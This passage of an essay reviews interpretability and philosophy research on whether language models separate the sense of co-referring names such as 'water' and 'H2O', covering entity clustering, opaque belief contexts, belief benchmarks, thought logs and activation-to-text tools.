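| Model | Cells that passed suppression, of 200 | Of those, passed injection | Same cell found under another form of the name |
|---|---|---|---|
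| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 | 30% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 | 50% |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 | 40% |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 | 30% |

Language models may spread their representation of an entity over many neurons, which a search for single neurons would miss. So finding a neuron that responds to both "water" and "H2O" would be good evidence that the two names lead to one representation, but failing to find one would be weak evidence that they don't.

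### Do mentions of one thing cluster together?

Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, compared whole activations instead of single neurons. They gave five models about 160,000 English sentences that mention known people, places and organisations, repeating each sentence twice in a row. They used the activation at the last token of the name in the second copy, because by then the model had processed the full sentence once. If a model identifies entities well, all mentions of Joe Biden should cluster together, whichever name the sentence uses, and the cluster should contain few mentions of anyone else. Their score combines these two requirements and runs from 0 to 1.

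To measure how much the names of one entity vary in spelling, they averaged over all pairs of its names

$$D(m, m') = \frac{L(m, m')}{\max(|m|, |m'|)},$$

where $L$ is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one name into the other, and $|m|$ is the length of a name. "Water" and "H2O" have no characters in common. Turning one into the other takes five changes, and the longer name has five letters, so $D = 5/5 = 1$, the highest possible value.

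In Llama-2 7B, the clustering score averaged over levels of spelling variation was 0.3 before the first layer and 0.81 after layer 8 of 32, but lower at layers 16 and 32. This fits the idea that names merge early and separate later. Sakata and colleagues suggest that preparing the next word interferes with identifying the entity. In every model, the score dropped noticeably when $D$ was above 0.8. For example, the basketball team Saski Baskonia, also known as Taugrés, scored only 0.5 in Llama-2 7B.

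The model's answers followed the same pattern. Sakata and colleagues asked Llama-2 7B to complete statements such as "[X] was founded in", using different names for the same organisation. The most common completion made up 71 per cent of the answers for 20 organisations that each had similar names, but only 39 per cent for 20 that each had very different names. They take this to support the idea that muddled internal states cause inconsistent answers. The result fits that idea, but more of the very different names may also be rare, and the model has probably learned less about rare names.

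"Water" and "H2O" are both common, so their different spellings may matter less than they did for Taugrés, but context could matter more. Sentences about Saski Baskonia are about basketball whichever name they use, so mentions of the club might cluster partly by topic. Sentences with "water" and "H2O" tend to differ in topic, which would make their activations differ more. A fair comparison would put each term in the same sentences.

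Sakata and colleagues also reduced each activation to 20 numbers, using a method that finds the directions that best separate labelled groups. High scores therefore show only that the entity's identity is easy to read from the activations. The method can't fully explain the high scores, since word vectors that ignore context scored much lower after the same treatment.

### From a description to a name

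A description can refer to the same thing as a name. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Before the Word*, asked whether a description that leaves out an object's name produces an activation like the one the name produces. The study used 200 everyday nouns and three small models, Qwen2-0.5B, SmolLM2-1.7B and Phi-3-mini.

Cárdenas Piepereit gave each model a description followed by "This object is called", then compared the activation at "called" with the activations produced by the right name and by ten other names about equally familiar to the model. The score was 1 if the right name was the most similar, 1/2 if it was second, 1/3 if it was third, and so on. Guessing would average about 0.27. At the best layer, the three models averaged 0.76, 0.90 and 0.91.

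The interventions gave less clear results. Copying the activations of the whole description into a prompt without one made the right name much more probable, but that is close to copying the description itself. Cárdenas Piepereit therefore also copied only the activation at "called". Halfway through the models' layers, this raised the log-probability of the name by at most 0.15 more than an activation from an unrelated description did, a factor of about 1.16 in probability. Three-quarters of the way through, the advantage was between 4.58 and 13.11. By then the model is close to producing its next word, so the copied activation may carry the name rather than a representation of the object. A third method, which inserted the activation into another prompt and checked whether the model produced the name, did little better than chance.

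A description can lead a model to a state that resembles the one its name produces. But a dictionary-style description of an everyday object comes close to giving the sense of its name, so a model could merge the two and still track sense. It would be more informative to compare two descriptions of water, one as the clear liquid in lakes and taps and the other as the compound with two hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom. If the first led to an activation closer to that for "water" and the second to one closer to that for "H2O", the model would be distinguishing two ways of presenting the substance even when neither name was in the prompt. Cárdenas Piepereit reports only how activations compare and what they cause, and makes no claim about their meaning.

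### Paperno's proposal

In *Frege in the (Residual) Stream*, a talk on how speakers choose expressions for things, Paperno (2026) makes the bolder proposal that researchers can recover all three parts of Frege's picture from a model's activations: the form of an expression, its sense, and information about its referent.

Some of the evidence that models represent form is that they select a rhyming word before they write the line that ends with it. Paperno's example for sense is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that is active on descriptions of the bridge in several languages and on pictures of it. This example is surprising, because a feature that responds to one bridge however it is presented looks more like a feature for a referent. Paperno's evidence for referents is work on how models keep track of who is where. A model that reads "Alice is in Paris, Bob is in Tokyo" marks Alice and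 Paris with one abstract label and Bob and Tokyo with another. If researchers swap the labels, the model answers as if Alice were in Tokyo.

Paperno's main example is an experiment by Song, Paperno and Gatt (2026), in *Who Is Left of Whom?*. They showed models simple scenes of coloured shapes, as pictures or text, and asked questions such as "Is the blue square to the left or right of the green triangle?" Here the blue square is the target, the object to be located, and the green triangle is the anchor. (Song and colleagues call the anchor the "reference", a use unrelated to Frege's.) The correct answer reverses if the shapes swap positions in the scene, or if they swap roles in the question while the scene stays the same.

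To isolate position, they took the activation $h$ at a shape's name in the question and subtracted the average $\mu$ for all shapes of that description, such as all blue squares. They then averaged the remainders for shapes in each position $p$:

$$\text{ID}_p = \text{average of } (h - \mu) \text{ over shapes at position } p.$$

If the square was on the left and the triangle on the right, they added $\text{ID}_{\text{right}} - \text{ID}_{\text{left}}$ to the square's activation and the opposite to the triangle's. At the best layer, this switched the preferred answer in 75.0 to 93.8 per cent of cases in three models that had seen a picture, and in 46.4 to 65.1 per cent in three text-only models. Random directions of the same size had much less effect.

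To isolate role, they compared the activation for the same shape when it was the target and when it was the anchor:

$$d_{\text{role}} = \text{average of } (h_{\text{target}} - h_{\text{anchor}}).$$

They averaged over questions that mention the target first and questions that mention the anchor first, so that the direction wouldn't just reflect word order. Weakening the direction reduced the models' preference for the correct answer by more than random changes did. Strengthening it made models more reliable. For example, when Pixtral was given descriptions of photographs, the share of questions it answered correctly both before and after the roles were swapped rose from 57.8 to 65.7 per cent.

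Song and colleagues changed position and role with separate interventions. The evidence that models use the position direction is more direct than the evidence for the role direction, because changing the position direction often reversed the answer. Showing that the two directions are fully independent would also require checking that each can still be read after the other is changed.

### Is a role in a question a sense?

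Paperno takes position to be a property of the referent, because it changes when the scene changes but not when the roles are swapped. Role changes only with the question, so Paperno takes it to be part of sense.

Frege's test suggests that a term's role isn't its sense. "The blue square is the blue square" is trivial, even though the phrase "the blue square" has a different role on each side of the identity. Someone who accepts "the blue square is left of the green triangle" can infer that the triangle is right of the square just by knowing how "left" and "right" are related. If "the blue square" changed its sense when it changed its role, the inference would need the further premise that this is still the same square.

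Paperno says only that role is a structural component of sense. That is reasonable for the question as a whole, because asking where the square is relative to the triangle isn't the same as asking where the triangle is relative to the square. But Frege's puzzle involves two different terms for one object, and in this experiment each shape has the same description in both roles.

Position is an awkward stand-in for reference too. If a blue square moves to the right, "the blue square" still refers to it. Position can also be part of a sense, as in "the one on the left". "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" differ in when and where Venus appears in the sky. So the experiment separates information about the scene from information about the structure of the question, but separating reference from sense would take another experiment.

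Paperno proposes an experiment that comes closer to testing this. The target is always the same red circle in the same place, and only the other shapes change. If none of them is a circle, "the circle" is enough to identify the target, but if one is a blue circle, a speaker has to say "the red circle". The two phrases present the same object in different ways. Researchers could then see at which layers a model selects the object and how to describe it. The model might select the object first, as older programs for generating descriptions did, or select both together, or select a phrase that happens to fit the object.

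### Features shared across languages

Translation supplies many different strings with nearly the same sense. Körner and colleagues tested whether a model can exchange one concept for another without changing the language of its output. In their example, they prompt the model to translate the Estonian word for "skirt" into French. They replace the activation at the end of the Estonian word with an average from prompts that translate "mill" between other languages, none of them Estonian or French. The model then outputs "moulin", the French word for "mill".

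They ran this test on 256 pairs of concepts at 26 stages in the training of EuroLLM-1.7B. From early in training, the model produced the new concept at least about as accurately as in ordinary translation for most pairs of languages. But some of the apparent improvements came from ambiguous words. French "femme" can mean "woman" or "wife", and replacing the activation of such a word can change which meaning the model translates without improving the translation.

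Other studies also support shared representations. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, found very similar features across languages, with differences emerging in later layers. They found the same shared structure in models they trained without English. Willison (2025), in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, reports Anthropic's finding that Claude 3.5 Haiku used similar internal mechanisms to process one prompt in three languages. Sharing depends on training, though. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) compared English and Mandarin sentences and found almost no sharing beyond chance in GPT-2, which learned mostly from English text, but more in multilingual Llama and Qwen models.

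A model can represent what languages share and still keep what distinguishes them. Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, ran 400,000 sentences, in Spanish, Portuguese and French versions, through Llama 3.2 1B. They averaged the activations over each sentence and compared that average with the one for each language. At the first, middle and last of the model's 16 layers, 98 or 99 per cent of sentences were closest to the average for their own language. So the model kept information about a sentence's language even where earlier studies had found shared concepts.

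If "water" and "eau" activate the same feature, the feature isn't tied to one spelling. But good translations share both sense and reference, so the feature might encode either. If the feature were inactive on "H2O", that would be better evidence that it encodes sense.

### Searching for "water" and "H2O"

The online catalogue Neuronpedia lists features that researchers have found with *sparse autoencoders*, small networks that learn to rebuild a model's activations from a large set of units, only a few of which are active at a time. One feature in layer 24 of Gemma-3-12B is automatically labelled as detecting chemical formulas, "especially H₂O", but it also has a second automatic label, "start white". The entry shows no examples of text on which the feature is active, and the words it makes more probable include "dioxygen" and "anions" but also "neutrinos" and "pallets". This isn't enough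 evidence to establish that the feature represents H2O.

Neuronpedia also has a GPT-2 small feature labeled "mentions of water". It makes "Water", "groundwater" and "Hydro" more probable, and "H2O" isn't among its ten strongest words. But the feature comes from the vectors that enter GPT-2's first layer, before attention has combined any tokens, so it couldn't respond to "H2O" as a whole if the tokenizer splits the formula. Comparing these two entries would mostly mean comparing two models at different depths.

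Even within one model, counting features wouldn't settle whether two names share a representation. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) argues that sparse autoencoders don't yield one correct set of units. A feature from a small autoencoder often splits into several narrower features in a larger one. A researcher might therefore find one feature for water with the small autoencoder and separate features for the liquid and the compound with the large one. Chalmers also points out that not every feature is a concept.

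### One concept with two labels, or two linked concepts?

Suppose that a researcher does compare the two terms in one model and finds that each activation has a shared part $s$ and a part of its own:

$$h_{\text{water}} \approx s + d_{\text{water}}, \qquad h_{\text{H2O}} \approx s + d_{\text{H2O}}.$$

The model could have a single concept, $s$, with $d_{\text{water}}$ and $d_{\text{H2O}}$ as labels that record spelling and tone. Or it could have two concepts, with their distinct senses in $d_{\text{water}}$ and $d_{\text{H2O}}$, and $s$ could be a link between them, such as stored information that water is H2O.

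*A Type Theory of Sense* (2026) formalizes the second arrangement for Hesperus and Phosphorus. It gives each name its own state and allows a move from one state to the other only after the discovery that they have the same object has been recorded. Conclusions reached under one name then also hold under the other. In a language model with this structure, the activations for the two names could share a lot, so finding a shared part wouldn't show that the model has only one concept.

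Saadi and Wang use a measure that is good at finding the shared part. They test whether a drug's trivial name leads to an activation that is closer to the one for its own SMILES string than to those for the other 895 drugs. Before comparing, they subtract the average activation for each kind of name. If $a$ is one kind of name and $b$ the other, the similarity of drug $i$ to drug $j$ is

$$\cos\!\big(h_i^{a} - \bar{h}^{a},\; h_j^{b} - \bar{h}^{b}\big).$$

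The subtraction removes what all the SMILES strings have in common. This includes the look of the notation, but also part of their sense, since they all present a drug by its structure. The measure is therefore better for finding a common referent than a difference in sense.

Interventions could distinguish the two arrangements. Suppose a search like Yona and colleagues' finds a cell for "water", and a researcher suppresses it and asks the model about H2O. If the model has one concept, it should have trouble both with everyday questions, such as whether H2O falls as rain, and with chemical ones, such as its molecular weight. If it has two linked concepts, it should have trouble only with the everyday questions, because it reaches those facts through the link. Training text contains sentences like "rain is mostly H2O", so the model may have stored some everyday facts under both names, which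 would obscure the difference. Researchers could avoid this by teaching it new facts under only one name.

A second intervention targets the parts that differ. In the scenario where Dalton's formula, HO, was right, a model that tracks two senses should output that a glass filled from the tap contains water but not H2O. The researcher then adds $d_{\text{H2O}} - d_{\text{water}}$ to the activation at "water" in the question without changing the text.

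| Intervention | One concept, two labels | Two linked concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Suppress the cell for "water", ask whether H2O falls as rain | recall fails | recall fails |
| Suppress the cell for "water", ask for the molecular weight of H2O | recall fails | recall survives |
| Add $d_{\text{H2O}} - d_{\text{water}}$ at "water", ask whether the glass contains water | still "yes", perhaps in a more technical tone | "yes" becomes "no" |

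The last result would need a control, because the formula "H2O" contains the number 2. A model could answer "no" by comparing that digit with the single hydrogen atom in the scenario, and the added difference might encode only the digit. The invented words "brell" and "tovane" avoid this problem because neither spelling indicates a composition. If adding the difference between their activations also changes the answer, and still does when the words swap roles, the model is using something it has learned about how each term picks out its substance.

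## Do models recognise when one name cannot replace another?

Replacing one name for a thing with another usually doesn't make a true sentence false. If Superman is strong, then Clark Kent is strong, because they are the same man. Reports of what people believe are an exception, because their truth can depend on how the believer thinks of the thing. A model that tracks sense should therefore treat a swap of names differently in these reports than in other sentences.

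### Lois Lane and a glass of water

In the Superman stories, Lois Lane admires Superman and works with Clark Kent, but doesn't realise that they are the same man. "Lois believes that Superman is strong" is true, while "Lois believes that Clark Kent is strong" seems false. An *opaque context* is a sentence frame in which swapping co-referring terms can change whether the sentence is true.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports* derives these verdicts from two principles. If someone sincerely and competently accepts a sentence, they believe what it expresses. If they competently deny it or withhold acceptance, they don't believe it. Lois accepts "Superman is strong" and denies "Clark Kent is strong", so "Lois believes that Superman is strong" is true and "Lois believes that Clark Kent is strong" is false.

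Suppose Ann has never heard of H2O. She fills a glass from the tap and believes it contains water, but it seems false that she believes it contains H2O. Unlike Lois, Ann doesn't deny anything. She can't competently reject a sentence containing a term she doesn't understand, so the second principle doesn't cover her case. The belief report seems false because nothing in her thinking about the glass corresponds to "H2O".

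However, not every belief report is meant to capture the believer's point of view. Someone can point at Clark Kent and truly say "Lois believes that he is strong", even though Lois wouldn't say this of Clark. On this *de re* reading, the report is about a certain man, and any name for him can replace another. On the *de dicto* reading, the wording has to fit how the believer thinks of him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The De Re/De Dicto Distinction* shows how to force the de re reading by moving the term out of the belief clause. "The H2O in the glass is such that Ann believes it is safe to drink" can be true even if Ann knows no chemistry.

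Belief reports in ordinary English can often be read either de re or de dicto. Zhang and Davidson, in *Interpreting referential noun phrases in belief reports*, use the example "Julie believes Elizabeth's poem will win the competition", which can be true de re even if Julie doesn't know who wrote the poem. Boivin found that both lawyers and non-lawyers agreed consistently on de dicto interpretations but varied a good deal in their de re judgements. So a model that accepts "Ann believes the glass contains H2O" may have missed the difference between the terms, or it may have read the report de re.

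### Someone else's point of view and one's own

Belief reports directly test only whether a model can keep track of how another person thinks of a thing, not whether the model itself has two ways of thinking of it. The first ability may seem to require the second, since someone who saw no difference between thinking of a man as Superman and thinking of him as Clark Kent could hardly understand Lois's mistake.

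The requirement is weaker than it looks, because people can track how someone else thinks of a thing without thinking of it that way themselves. Some psychologists explain how people follow one another's beliefs in terms of mental files, with one set for a person's own view and another for each person whose view they are tracking. *Intensionality is more cognitively demanding than false belief in adults* (Yeung and Cheung, 2024) gives the example of an observer who sees a dog and realises that somebody else has taken it for a wolf. The observer opens a "wolf" file for the other person, which requires knowing what wolves are but not thinking of this animal as one. Similarly, a chemist who had merged everything about water and H2O into one file could still understand that Ann knows the substance only as what comes out of the tap.

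Being able to think of a thing in two ways doesn't guarantee correct reasoning about other people's beliefs either. Huemer, Perner and Leahy (2017), in *Mental files theory of mind*, describe an experiment in which children learn that a rubber die is also an eraser. A puppet, Heinz, then sees the die go into one box and an ordinary eraser into another. Most children aged four to six correctly say that Heinz doesn't know the die is an eraser. But when asked where he will go to get an eraser, they wrongly choose the die's box as often as the ordinary eraser's.

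Huemer and colleagues tested 129 children on four versions of the task and found this error mainly when Heinz saw the die after the children had learned that it was an eraser. If he had seen it earlier, or had only heard someone say where "the die" was, children at the same stage of development were right at least 73 per cent of the time.

A model might also pass a simple test without either ability, by never swapping names after "believes". This rule gives the expected verdicts about Lois and Ann, but it fails with translation. Suppose Pierre, who speaks only French, looks at the glass and says that it contains "eau". Pierre believes the glass contains water, although he doesn't understand the English word. To be right about both Pierre and Ann, a model must accept "water" as a replacement for "eau" but reject "H2O" as a replacement for "water". That requires information about the senses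 of the terms, even if that information is only about how people use them.

### GPT-2 and BERT

The closest experiment on language models is now four years old. Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022), in *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, began with a formal definition of opacity. Let $l$ and $r$ be the text to the left and right of a term, and let double brackets stand for what an expression means. The context is opaque if there are terms $e_1$ and $e_2$ that fit into it such that

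$$[\![e_1]\!] = [\![e_2]\!] \quad\text{but}\quad [\![l\,e_1\,r]\!] \neq [\![l\,e_2\,r]\!].$$

For "Lois believes that ... is strong", the two terms could be "Superman" and "Clark Kent".

Wu and colleagues proved that a language with opaque contexts can't give every expression the same meaning wherever it occurs. They assume that the meaning of a sentence is some function $f$ of the meanings its parts have in that sentence. If those meanings never varied with context, then

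$$[\![l\,e_1\,r]\!] = f([\![l]\!], [\![e_1]\!], [\![r]\!]) = f([\![l]\!], [\![e_2]\!], [\![r]\!]) = [\![l\,e_2\,r]\!],$$

which contradicts the definition of opacity. The middle step works only if "Superman" and "Clark Kent" mean the same when they stand alone. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that one could deny this. If a name's meaning is its epistemic intension, the two names differ in meaning everywhere, and they can keep those meanings inside a belief report.

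The theorem matters for learning because Merrill and others had already shown that, if every expression in a language has a fixed meaning, a learner told only which expressions are equivalent can in principle learn to recognise equivalence in general. There is no such guarantee for other languages. Wu and colleagues trained a GPT-2-style model on an invented logical language, then used a probe to predict from its activations whether two new formulas had the same truth value. The probe was right 98.8 per cent of the time when the symbols had fixed meanings, and 79.9 per cent when the meanings of some symbols depended on context.

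For English, they made pairs of sentences that differ only in using a name or a description:

- "She wants to meet Yuri Gagarin" and "She wants to meet the first person in space" count as not equivalent, because she may not know that Gagarin was the first person in space.
- "He speaks Lao" and "He speaks the official language of Laos" count as equivalent.

The experiment used only facts that the model could complete correctly, to ensure that it had at least associated the name with the description. A probe then classified each pair from the activations of GPT-2-XL or BERT-large. It scored 100 per cent for both models, but it could have done this just by detecting a verb such as "wants".

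To remove this clue, Wu and colleagues joined two clauses, as in "He speaks Lao and she wants to meet Yuri Gagarin." Every sentence then contained an attitude verb, and the correct label depended on which clause contained the swap. Accuracy fell to 50.4 per cent for GPT-2-XL and 51.0 per cent for BERT-large, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The probe on GPT-2-XL labelled most pairs "equivalent", so it was correct on 85.3 per cent of equivalent pairs but only 15.5 per cent of non-equivalent pairs.

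A failed probe doesn't prove that the information is absent. When Wu and colleagues trained a BERT-style model on the logical language, a simple probe did no better than chance (50.1 per cent) at telling whether two formulas had the same truth value. Yet the same model could fill in the truth value of a single formula with 95.4 per cent accuracy, so it had information about truth values that the probe couldn't detect.

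Further training also improved the results for English. Both models still did no better than chance with up to 10,000 labelled pairs, but came close to 100 per cent with enough examples. The distinction therefore seems learnable, though Wu and colleagues caution that the models may have learned a subtler shortcut.

Even a good score on these pairs would be weak evidence that a model distinguishes the senses of "water" and "H2O". Somebody other than Gagarin could have been the first person in space, so the name and the description differ in ordinary intension, as "cordate" and "renate" do. A model could tell them apart without making the finer distinctions that Frege's puzzle requires. Wu and colleagues avoided pairs of names because such pairs are hard to collect and harder to analyse. Their labels also assume the de dicto reading. On the de re reading, "She wants to meet the first person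 in space" is true of anyone who wants to meet Gagarin.

### False beliefs and newer models

Researchers have done much more work on whether models can attribute false beliefs. In a typical story, Max puts chocolate in a box and leaves, someone moves the chocolate, and the model has to say where Max thinks it is. *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 46 kinds of task about other people's minds. The best, including GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max, scored above 80 per cent overall. On the kinds of task that earlier benchmarks had used, most questions had an average accuracy of 90 to 100 per cent across all the models. Accuracy was lower on questions about what one person believes another person believes.

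Success with false beliefs doesn't imply success with opaque contexts. *The Development of Understanding Opacity in Preschoolers* (Gut, Haman and colleagues, 2020) reports that children typically pass false-belief tests at about four but opacity tests only between about five and seven. Psychologists disagree about whether younger children lack a concept or the opacity tests are just harder, and children found one simplified opacity test no harder than a false-belief test. But adults find opacity harder too. Yeung and Cheung told 35 adults that an object was both a fork and a spoon, and that a man thought it was a fork. The adults then had to reject a picture of him thinking of a spoon. They were less accurate than when the man wrongly thought the object was a knife.

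*CogToM* includes false beliefs about identity, but these arise when one thing looks, sounds or smells like another, and don't involve two names for one thing.

KaBLE, a benchmark of 13,000 questions by Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024), tests whether models can separate belief from fact. Some questions have the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The answer is yes even when X is false, but the models tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, were right only 54.4 per cent of the time about false first-person beliefs. They were right 80.7 per cent of the time about a third person's beliefs. Scimex's *Large language models still struggle to tell fact from opinion* reports that the published study covered 24 models, all of which had trouble with false first-person beliefs.

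The models seem to fail because they misread the task. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase*, gave ten openly available models KaBLE questions, expressing the belief in 18 ways. When a model's written reasoning checked whether the claim was true, it answered correctly for only 25.1 per cent of false claims, compared with 75.8 per cent otherwise. For "believe" and three similar verbs, telling models not to check the facts raised accuracy on false claims from 48.3 to 80.7 per cent, while telling them to check lowered it to 37.2 per cent. The models could therefore mostly report the belief, but they often answered whether the claim was true instead.

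These questions repeat a clause from the statement, so a model can answer by matching strings, without determining whether another name could replace the original one.

Tests of de re and de dicto readings are older. *Reasoning about Ambiguous Definite Descriptions* (2023) gave models sentences whose descriptions could be read either way, along with the facts they needed to choose. The ambiguity also arises outside belief reports. For example, "The shortest spy might not have been a spy" is absurd if it means that someone could be the shortest spy without being a spy, but true if it means that the person who is the shortest spy might have chosen another career. GPT-4 did best when it reasoned step by step, and every model did worse on de re cases than on de dicto ones. There seem to be no comparable results for models released in 2025 or 2026.

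### The missing test

No published study appears to have tested models from 2025 or 2026 on belief reports in which one co-referring name replaces another. The Ann and Pierre examples could be used for such a test. This table shows the answers that three strategies would produce if the belief reports are read de dicto.

| Question | Follows reference only | Never swaps names after "believes" | Tracks sense |
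|---|---|---|---|
| Is there H2O in Ann's glass? | yes | yes | yes |
| Does Ann believe that the glass contains water? | yes | yes | yes |
| Does Ann believe that the glass contains H2O? | yes | no | no |
| Does Pierre, who called it "eau", believe that the glass contains water? | yes | no | yes |

Nguyen and Salim's results suggest a complication. The glass does contain H2O, so a model that checks the facts instead of considering Ann's beliefs would answer yes to every question, just like one that follows reference only. An investigator could avoid this by filling the glass with a clear oil that Ann mistakes for water. A model that checks the facts would then answer that she does not believe it contains water, while one that follows reference only would still answer that she believes it contains both water and H2O.

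The de re reading would still be available, but an investigator could avoid it by asking what someone will do, as in the experiment with Heinz. For example, a prompt could use the invented words "brell" and "tovane" and describe an islander who has a jar of brell but has never heard the word "tovane". The prompt states that brell is tovane, and then a letter arrives asking the islander to send some tovane. A model that tracks what the islander knows should predict that the islander will send a puzzled reply instead of the resin. If the letter instead uses a neighbouring village's word for the resin, which the islander uses interchangeably with "brell", the model should predict that the islander will send some. The investigator could also vary whether the prompt reveals that brell is tovane before or after it introduces the islander, since that order affected the children's answers.

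## Does the distinction matter for saying what a model believes?

Reporting what a model believes involves the same choice of names as reporting what a person such as Ann or Pierre believes. "The model believes that the flask contains water" and "the model believes that the flask contains H2O" may lead a reader to expect different behaviour. This choice is starting to matter in practice because some researchers want to produce such reports automatically.

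### Thought logs

*Propositional interpretability* is Chalmers's name for explaining an AI system in terms of its propositional attitudes, such as beliefs and goals. He argues that finding which concepts are active in a model isn't enough, because KILL and HUMANS could both be active whether the model was representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Finding a whole proposition isn't enough either, because the system might believe it, want it to be true or only be supposing it.

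The long-term aim is a *thought log*, a list of a model's attitudes as they change. A second system would produce it from the computational facts about the model, perhaps along with facts about its surroundings. In Chalmers's small example, the log of a chess program starts with the goal of winning and a credence of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, followed by the goal of making that move and then the move itself.

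Chalmers takes the format of an entry from David Lewis, who in 1974 imagined an interpreter who knows all the physical facts about a man called Karl and has to work out what Karl believes, desires and means. An entry in Lewis's format gives the attitude, its strength and the time. It also uses a sentence to specify the proposition Karl believes, so the interpreter has to choose a sentence. If propositions are sets of possible worlds, and Kripke is right that water is necessarily H2O, "the flask contains water" and "the flask contains H2O" express the same proposition and make the same entry. On the standard view that Chalmers starts from, propositions are structures built from concepts, and the two sentences make different entries.

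### Water, H2O or dihydrogen monoxide?

Suppose a language model controls a laboratory robot, and all it knows about flask 3 is that the label reads "water". It then receives four instructions. Two are arbitrary rules about stickers, so the model can't have learned what to do from its training text. The table compares a model that links the names "water", "H2O" and "dihydrogen monoxide" with one that knows something under each name but hasn't connected the names.

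| Instruction | Model that links the names | Model that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Revive the wilting plant | uses flask 3 | uses flask 3 |
| Put a blue sticker on any flask of H2O | marks flask 3 | leaves it unmarked |
| Put a red sticker on any flask of dihydrogen monoxide | marks flask 3 | leaves it unmarked |
| List the flasks that contain hydrogen | includes flask 3 | probably leaves it out |

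The last result is only probable because a model could have learned separately that water contains hydrogen.

For the model that doesn't link the names, "believes that flask 3 contains water" is the only good entry. A reader would expect a blue sticker from "H2O" and a red one from "dihydrogen monoxide", and a reader who knows how chemists name compounds would expect both from either entry. A third kind of model links the two chemical names to each other but not to "water". If the label had read "H2O", this model would apply both stickers, as the second reader expects, and might let the plant die.

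For the model that links all three names, any of them supports the right predictions, provided that the log also records the links. Suppose that the model's credence is 0.97 that flask 3 contains water and 0.99 that water is H2O. If its credences are coherent, then

$$c(\text{flask 3 contains H2O}) \;\geq\; 0.97 + 0.99 - 1 = 0.96 .$$

If the model's credence that water is H2O were only 0.5, the guaranteed minimum would fall to 0.47, and a reader could no longer predict the blue sticker.

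The choice of name still matters when the linking model revises its beliefs. Suppose flask 3 is labeled "water", and the model learns that the liquid in our lakes and taps contains no hydrogen. It should still believe that the flask contains water, but stop believing that it contains H2O. If the flask had instead come from a supplier who makes H2O by burning hydrogen, the model should still believe that it contains H2O, but stop believing that it contains water. Chalmers proposes that an ideal log would include the reasons for each attitude, linking it to the earlier attitudes that supported it. Those links would show which belief about the flask is based on the other, and so which one the model should give up.

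### Beliefs that depend on surroundings

If Putnam is right, even whether a model believes that flask 3 contains water depends on more than the model's internal states. A copy of the model in a Twin Earth laboratory could have the same activations, but its belief would be about XYZ. Chalmers offers three ways to handle this in a log.

1. The logging system can take facts about the surroundings as part of its input. It isn't obvious how to specify them, though, and some may be unknown.
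2. The log can record only narrow content, which the model and its copy share.
3. The log can use facts about the surroundings where they are available, and descriptions where they aren't. "The clear liquid around here" could replace "water", and Chalmers thinks this would usually lose little explanatory power.

The first answer alone doesn't help with the flask, because our surroundings connect "water" and "H2O" to the same substance. A log that recorded only the substance each belief is about would contain the same entry for both models in the table. A description is more useful, since "flask 3 contains the clear liquid around here" lets us predict what the robot will do with the plant without implying anything about stickers. But laboratories hold many clear liquids, and it is unclear where "here" is for a model that runs in a data centre and answers questions from several continents.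 For the robot, "the liquid that people drink and that comes out of the taps" would be a safer entry.

### Editing a belief under one name

Someone who edits a model's beliefs also has to choose a name. Chalmers describes the method used to make GPT-J say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. Researchers give the model the words "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it continues with "Paris". They run it again with the activations for "The Eiffel Tower" corrupted, so that it no longer produces "Paris". Then they restore the original activations at different layers to see which ones bring the answer back. Apart from the last layer, where the model is about to output the word, a middle layer usually matters most. The researchers adjust that layer until the model produces "Rome".

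Some related outputs change too, such as travel advice for people who want to see the tower. But the edited model doesn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". Because the method separates even "cheese" from "fromage", using it to convince the robot that flask 3 contains alcohol instead of water might not change the robot's belief that the flask contains H2O. A log that tracked only the word "water" would still show a successful edit.

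The method separates "cheese" and "fromage" even though they have the same sense, so a difference in sense can't be the reason. It would presumably also separate "water" and "H2O" even if the model had a single sense for both, so that result would not show that the model has two.

A probe can have the same weakness. Chalmers describes work by Feng and colleagues, who read propositions out of a model's activations. One of their probes finds names such as "Greg", another finds countries such as "Italy", and a third determines which name goes with which country. Together they produce statements such as *LivesIn(Greg, Italy)*. A version for the laboratory would need a probe for substances, trained on a fixed list of labels. If the list had "water" but not "H2O", the probe could only record a flask of H2O as water or miss it. If the list had both, the probe could score perfectly by detecting spelling.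 The researcher's list would therefore largely determine whether the log distinguished the two terms, regardless of whether the model did.

Feature labels raise a similar problem. Researchers will probably label a feature "water" if it is active on text about rivers and taps, whether it responds to the word, to an everyday way of thinking about the substance, or to the substance under any name. Labels can also be too specific. Chalmers notes that other bridges can activate the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet. A researcher should therefore test a "water" feature on "eau", "H2O" and "dihydrogen monoxide" before using it to fill in a log.

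### Translating activations into text

Some newer tools describe activations in ordinary sentences instead of assigning labels. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the AI company Anthropic increasingly needs to inspect activations directly, because newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down and investigations of unwanted behaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. A tool that translates activations into sentences has to choose a name for the liquid in the flask, such as "water" or "H2O".

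Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built a tool of this kind with two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The first turns an activation $h$ into a short text, and the second turns the text back into an activation $\hat{h}$. Training rewards them for making $\hat{h}$ close to $h$. The score is the fraction of variance explained,

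$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } \|h - \hat{h}\|^2}{\text{average of } \|h - \bar{h}\|^2},$$

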